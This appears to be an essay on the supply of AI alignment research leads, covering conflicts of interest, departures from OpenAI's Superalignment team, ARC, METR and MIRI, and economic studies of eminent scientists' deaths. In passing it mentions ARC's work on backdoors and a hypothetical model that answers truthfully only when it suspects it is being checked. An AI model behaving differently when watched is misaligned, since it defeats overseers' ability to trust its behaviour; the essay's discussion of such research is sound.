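But his main job in 2024 was evaluating models. CAISI can still ask for his advice, except on the subject the government hired him for. How much it has lost depends on how many evaluations he was still running as an adviser. His change of title suggests that other people may have taken over much of that work. His advice would have been especially valuable in September, when CAISI had no permanent director.

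Christiano may reduce risk more on OpenAI's safety committee than he could at CAISI. If so, his move was a good decision for him and perhaps for everyone else. But he also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and CAISI now has one fewer expert to help verify them.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Christiano worked for OpenAI, started what became its best-known independent tester, ran safety for a government tester, and now helps oversee OpenAI as a board member. None of this suggests that he did anything wrong, but in a field with hundreds of experienced leads, OpenAI could have chosen a board member who wasn't advising the government body that tests its models.

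A government can reduce such conflicts by refusing to hire people with ties to companies, but then it loses many of the people who know how frontier models work. If the administration removed Burns because of his past at Anthropic, it applied a stricter standard to him than to Christiano, who had a current role at OpenAI. The difference is arguably justified, since a director can't recuse himself from all model evaluations and still run a testing centre. But the administration clashed with Anthropic in 2026, so politics may explain the decision better than concern about conflicts of interest.

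Britain has accepted technical leaders with past ties to AI companies. Leung came from OpenAI, and Irving had worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind. Past employment is a smaller problem than a current post because the person no longer has a duty to the company, though they may still own its shares or want to return. Clear rules on selling shares, and a waiting period before joining a company the institute has tested, would partly address these conflicts, but they would also make government jobs less attractive to the people the institute most wants to hire.

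Irving now has two roles as well. He left UK AISI for family reasons and became chief scientist of Resolution, the new alignment nonprofit, but planned to stay on as an adviser to the institute. His conflict of interest is smaller than Christiano's because Resolution doesn't make the models that UK AISI tests, but it would matter if Resolution applied for the institute's research grants.

### Whether the institutes create new leads

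Hiring someone like Irving or Christiano moves an existing research lead into government but doesn't increase the total number of leads. The same is probably true of Summerfield. Abate, however, came from a neighbouring field and may become a new lead in AI safety.

UK AISI has probably created some leads itself. At one lead for every five to ten people, its more than 100 technical staff would need at least 10 to 20 leads. Only a few of its senior people are well known for leading teams elsewhere, so it must have found or developed the rest. Irving's safety-case team split into several teams, each of which needed a lead. Joseph Bloom went from personal grants to a senior post there. In 2026, Benjamin Hilton was hiring for the new team on AI agents, with Irving as its adviser. This lets an experienced lead help a less established one without taking over the job.

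Much less is known about where senior staff go when they leave. Irving and the colleagues who joined Resolution have stayed in the field, and Christiano's experience now benefits OpenAI as well as the government. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on testing models before release, went to a policy think tank and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. He may not have been a lead, and three careers are too few to show a pattern. The institutes could publish the previous and next jobs of everyone who has headed a technical team, if security rules allow it.

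Irving ended his farewell by inviting an experienced research director to "come and do my job". UK AISI will add a lead to the field if it gives the job to someone who learned to lead there, but if it hires a lead from Google DeepMind, DeepMind will have to look for a replacement.

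## What happens to an agenda when its lead leaves

When a research lead leaves, the agenda they directed may suffer, and an agenda that can't continue without one particular person has key-person dependence. Irving's successor at UK AISI will at least have a large technical staff and a published list of open problems. Many alignment agendas have only a few people working on them and much less written down.

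### How an agenda comes to depend on one person

Leads make many choices whose reasons nobody writes down. Suppose a group tests its methods only on small models, because the lead tried larger ones two years ago and got different results from every training run. The group's papers describe the experiments on small models and leave out the failed attempt. If the lead leaves, a successor may waste three months repeating that attempt. Or the successor may stick to small models long after the problem has disappeared, because everyone assumes there was a good reason.

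Funding can depend on the lead too, since funders often support a small group because they trust its founder. Inside a company, a team needs someone who can argue successfully for computing power. Collaborators may also leave, since many joined to work with the lead and could easily find another job.

After its lead leaves, an agenda can continue under a successor, shrink to fewer people and fewer questions, or stop. It can also move with the lead, as at least part of UK AISI's alignment work did when Irving and several colleagues joined Resolution. These outcomes can overlap, because an agenda that stops at one employer may continue at another.

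| Agenda | Who left, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, in practice in November 2023, and Jan Leike in May 2024 | Stopped as a team, and partly moved to Anthropic |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Nobody, but its lead got a new job in early 2026 | Stopped |
| Theory, Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano, April 2024 | Continued under Jacob Hilton until Christiano returned in 2026 |
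| Agent Foundations, MIRI | The whole team, June 2024 | Left MIRI with its researchers, who had to find new funding |
| Model testing, Alignment Research Center | Christiano, who later cut his ties | Continued under Beth Barnes as METR, and grew |

An agenda can end for reasons other than its lead's departure. The employer may already have withdrawn support, the ideas may have failed, or other researchers may have found something better to work on. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

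### Superalignment and Mission Alignment at OpenAI

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to that. OpenAI hadn't told the team whether it would get 5% a year or most of the total in the fourth year. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity.

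In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. By then it had effectively lost Sutskever. He had voted to fire Sam Altman in November, and after Altman came back, Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for more. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, but it could still have worsened without him.

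Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. According to Quartz, the company said other research groups would absorb the work. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who left the company, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

Some of the agenda seems to have moved to Anthropic. Leike now manages alignment researchers there, Burns worked there for a time, and Kirchner helped write Anthropic's 2026 study of AI agents that do alignment research. That study is close to Superalignment's original plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher.

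OpenAI's withdrawal of support explains the end of the team better than Leike's departure does, because the shortage of computers came first and was one of his reasons for leaving. Losing Sutskever probably made it easier for OpenAI to keep refusing the team's requests. There is little sign that the team's ideas had failed, since ten months with too few computers was hardly a fair test. But OpenAI's leaders preferred a different kind of research. When Leike criticised the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Most of this account comes from people who sympathised with the team, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

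OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example because its lead, Joshua Achiam, hadn't left the company when the team closed. Altman announced the team, with Achiam as its lead, in September 2024. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

It isn't clear that the field lost a research agenda either. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cited OpenAI's description of a team that worked to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy. But Ftrain quoted a different version of the article, which said the team's job was to communicate the company's mission to the public and its employees. If that is accurate, the closure has little to do with the shortage of research leads.

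OpenAI does keep filling one safety post, the head of safety systems. Johannes Heidecke took it over from Lilian Weng, and an interim head followed him. Stan notes that in the reorganisation around Heidecke's exit, OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in under two years. The work continues through these changes because the company has to test models before it releases them. Research on systems that don't exist yet has no such deadline, so it is probably much easier to drop when the person who argued for it leaves.

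### Two agendas that Paul Christiano left

Christiano's move into government is a useful comparison because he left two agendas that had begun at the same small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's theory team tries to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. A good enough explanation would let researchers predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. For example, they might learn that a model gives truthful answers only when its input suggests that somebody is checking.

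An old ARC job advertisement listed Christiano as the leader of the theory team and Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton as its only other permanent members. When Christiano left, the team therefore lost its founder, who was a third of its permanent staff. Hilton became executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

ARC continued its research. It published a paper on backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. It also described its work as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. A further article explained the vision connecting these projects. A successor who can write such an article probably understands the reasons behind the agenda.

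The team also grew, and ARC now lists four full-time researchers besides Christiano, up from two before he left, although Xu isn't among them. One of the newer members, Mike Winer, was a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025).

ARC's growth was still slow, but Christiano's absence may not be the main reason, because ARC had already paused hiring in January 2024, about three months before his government appointment. Its ideas have not clearly failed or succeeded. Christiano is now executive director again, and Hilton runs research. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is wrong, ARC may well find out within a year.

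Christiano came back to much the same agenda that Hilton had kept going. ARC now has two people who have led it, which should make it less dependent on either. That matters because he still advises the government one day a week and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The other agenda was model testing at ARC Evals, later renamed METR. Christiano was a board member and technical adviser there but is no longer affiliated with it. Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano at ARC Evaluations* reports that Beth Barnes led the project when it became a separate organisation, and that Christiano declined further involvement because of his government job.

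METR is now much larger than ARC and has published widely used measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It survived partly because Barnes was already running it and it could raise its own money. But companies and governments badly wanted this kind of testing, so it might have grown even under a less capable leader. The same person left both agendas, so the difference in their growth probably has more to do with demand for the work than with his absence. METR may now depend on Barnes as much as ARC once depended on Christiano.

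### MIRI's Agent Foundations team

An agenda can also end when its sponsors stay but lose confidence in it, as happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Its Agent Foundations team studied basic theoretical questions, such as how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself. According to MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had set out their view of these problems in the series *Embedded Agency*.

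Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. According to MIRI (2024), they increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with separate funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided against both, and the researchers left at the end of June 2024.

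Work on the agenda began to slow before the team left. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He then applied for grants and looked for jobs. By August he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding.

Some people thought the split might help. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, a reader who was helping the researchers find a new legal home at first thought the decision was a really bad move. After talking to them, the reader concluded that they would be better off controlling their own budget and research questions than working in an organisation that had little hope for their work. But the researchers hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Another reader thought they shouldn't try to agree on either, and preferred a loose organisation in which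 each person followed their own ideas.

MIRI's leaders mainly judged the work too slow rather than wrong. They had already been disappointed by a separate research push begun in 2017. MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes Soares's verdict, from December 2020, that this push had "largely failed". In the comments on MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, one MIRI employee took a much more favourable view of Agent Foundations and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

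A summary of MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 put its reserves at about two years of spending, so lack of money doesn't seem to explain the decision. MIRI had turned to communications and policy, and in 2026 it launched StopWatch, a daily commentary on AI news, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Garrabrant and Demski still wanted to do the research, but the agenda's place at MIRI had depended on Soares and Yudkowsky, who weren't doing most of it.

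### What happened when leading scientists died

Cases like these can't show how much a lead's departure matters, because leads choose when to leave and often do so when the agenda is already in trouble. A death usually has nothing to do with how the research is going, so economists have used the deaths of eminent scientists to measure what happens to the people and subjects they leave behind.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover.

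Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole subfields. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used the subjects and wording of papers to define 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. They then compared how much each group changed after the death, to remove trends that affected both.

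Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the dead scientist's subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the combined change should be about:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% = 5.4%

The measured change in total output was 5.2%, too imprecise to rule out no change. The 20.7% fall is much larger than the fall in the 2008 study, perhaps because collaborators moved to other subjects and kept publishing there. The two studies used different samples, so this is only a guess.

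Most of the additional work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere, and much of the growth came from papers that didn't build on the star's work. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

Few of the stars could have kept newcomers out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and only three edited journals. But newcomers entered mainly after the deaths of the most eminent stars. Papers by newcomers increased by about 13% where the star had an above-average citation record, and by only 4% elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge famous scientists on their own subjects. Newcomers also seemed less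 likely to enter when the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, though this result is less certain.

### Is every lost lead a loss?

These results suggest that a lead's departure isn't always a pure loss. If a lead's reputation keeps others from trying a different approach, the subject may improve after the lead leaves. In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published article is more cautious and leaves open whether society gains. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, so their papers on the dead scientist's subject replaced work they would have done on something else. Alignment is also a young field, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a dominant scientist may help such a field by giving it shared assumptions and methods.

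An alignment agenda would probably lose more than a biomedical subfield, because the lead's collaborators usually do a much larger share of the work. If the same percentages applied, total output would fall whenever collaborators produced more than about 29% of the papers. If they produced 80%, it would fall by about 15%. When Christiano left ARC, his collaborators were doing a similarly large share of its theory work, since everyone on the permanent team worked with him.

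Outsiders may also find alignment harder to enter. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, and they don't know whether their results apply to companies. When a lead leaves a lab, only people with access to its models can take over some of the experiments. Theoretical work is easier to enter, and many applicants to the Alignment Project hoped to enter it.

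Unlike a scientist who has died, a lead who changes jobs can still answer a successor's questions, or return, as Christiano did. They can also hire their old collaborators, which reduces the loss to the field but leaves the old employer worse off.

Departures can also produce new leads. Hilton came to run ARC because Christiano left, and Nanda took over a team at Google DeepMind because its lead stepped down. Both might have become leads anyway, but perhaps later. The field should worry most about losing a lead whose colleagues couldn't take over and whose subject nobody else is ready to enter. If several capable people were waiting for a chance to disagree with the lead, the departure may do some good.

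### Co-leads, written agendas and successors

A co-lead is the most obvious protection against a lead's departure. Suppose a lead has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. An agenda with one lead then has a 44% chance of keeping that person for five years. Now suppose the agenda has two leads, who leave independently, and can always replace one within a year. It fails only if both leave in the same year, so its chance of getting through five years is (1 − 0.15²)⁵, or 89%.

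But co-leads often leave for the same reason. If there is also a 5% chance each year of a dispute that drives out both, the 89% falls to 69%. Superalignment had two leads and still lost both within six months. Leike could direct the research but couldn't replace Sutskever's influence over the company. A second lead protects an agenda best if each lead can do the other's essential work, including raising money.

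Writing an agenda down does more to preserve its ideas than to keep its team together. *Embedded Agency* gave other researchers a way into MIRI's questions, but it didn't persuade MIRI to keep funding the work. To help a successor, a document needs to explain which approaches the group rejected and why, and which results would make the group change course. A funder could ask for two pages of this with every renewal. OpenAI also put its 20% compute promise in writing, but that did little good because the promise didn't specify a yearly amount.

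Organisations can also choose a successor early. ARC chose someone who already worked closely with Christiano, and the agenda survived, but one case isn't much evidence. The 2019 study offers an indirect test, because 229 of the scientists died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly. Those who were ill had time for what Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning", such as preparing a close collaborator to take over. Newcomers entered the subfields in both cases. The researchers didn't record who had prepared a successor, so planning may still have helped.

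Another option is to separate running the organisation from directing the research. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, appointed its first chief executive in September 2026 and kept Lewis Hammond as research director. If Hammond left, the chief executive would still know the funders and staff. But this arrangement wouldn't replace his research judgement, and it is too new to have been tested by a departure.

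A group can find out how much it depends on its lead before anyone resigns. The lead could take a month off without answering messages, while colleagues list every decision they have to postpone. The group could then write down the reasoning colleagues lacked, or let someone else practise making those decisions.

Funders could also agree in advance to pay a group for six months after its lead leaves. That would cost $300,000 for four researchers at $150,000 a year each. Demski and his colleagues could have used that time to choose a leader and plan their research before they had to look for money.
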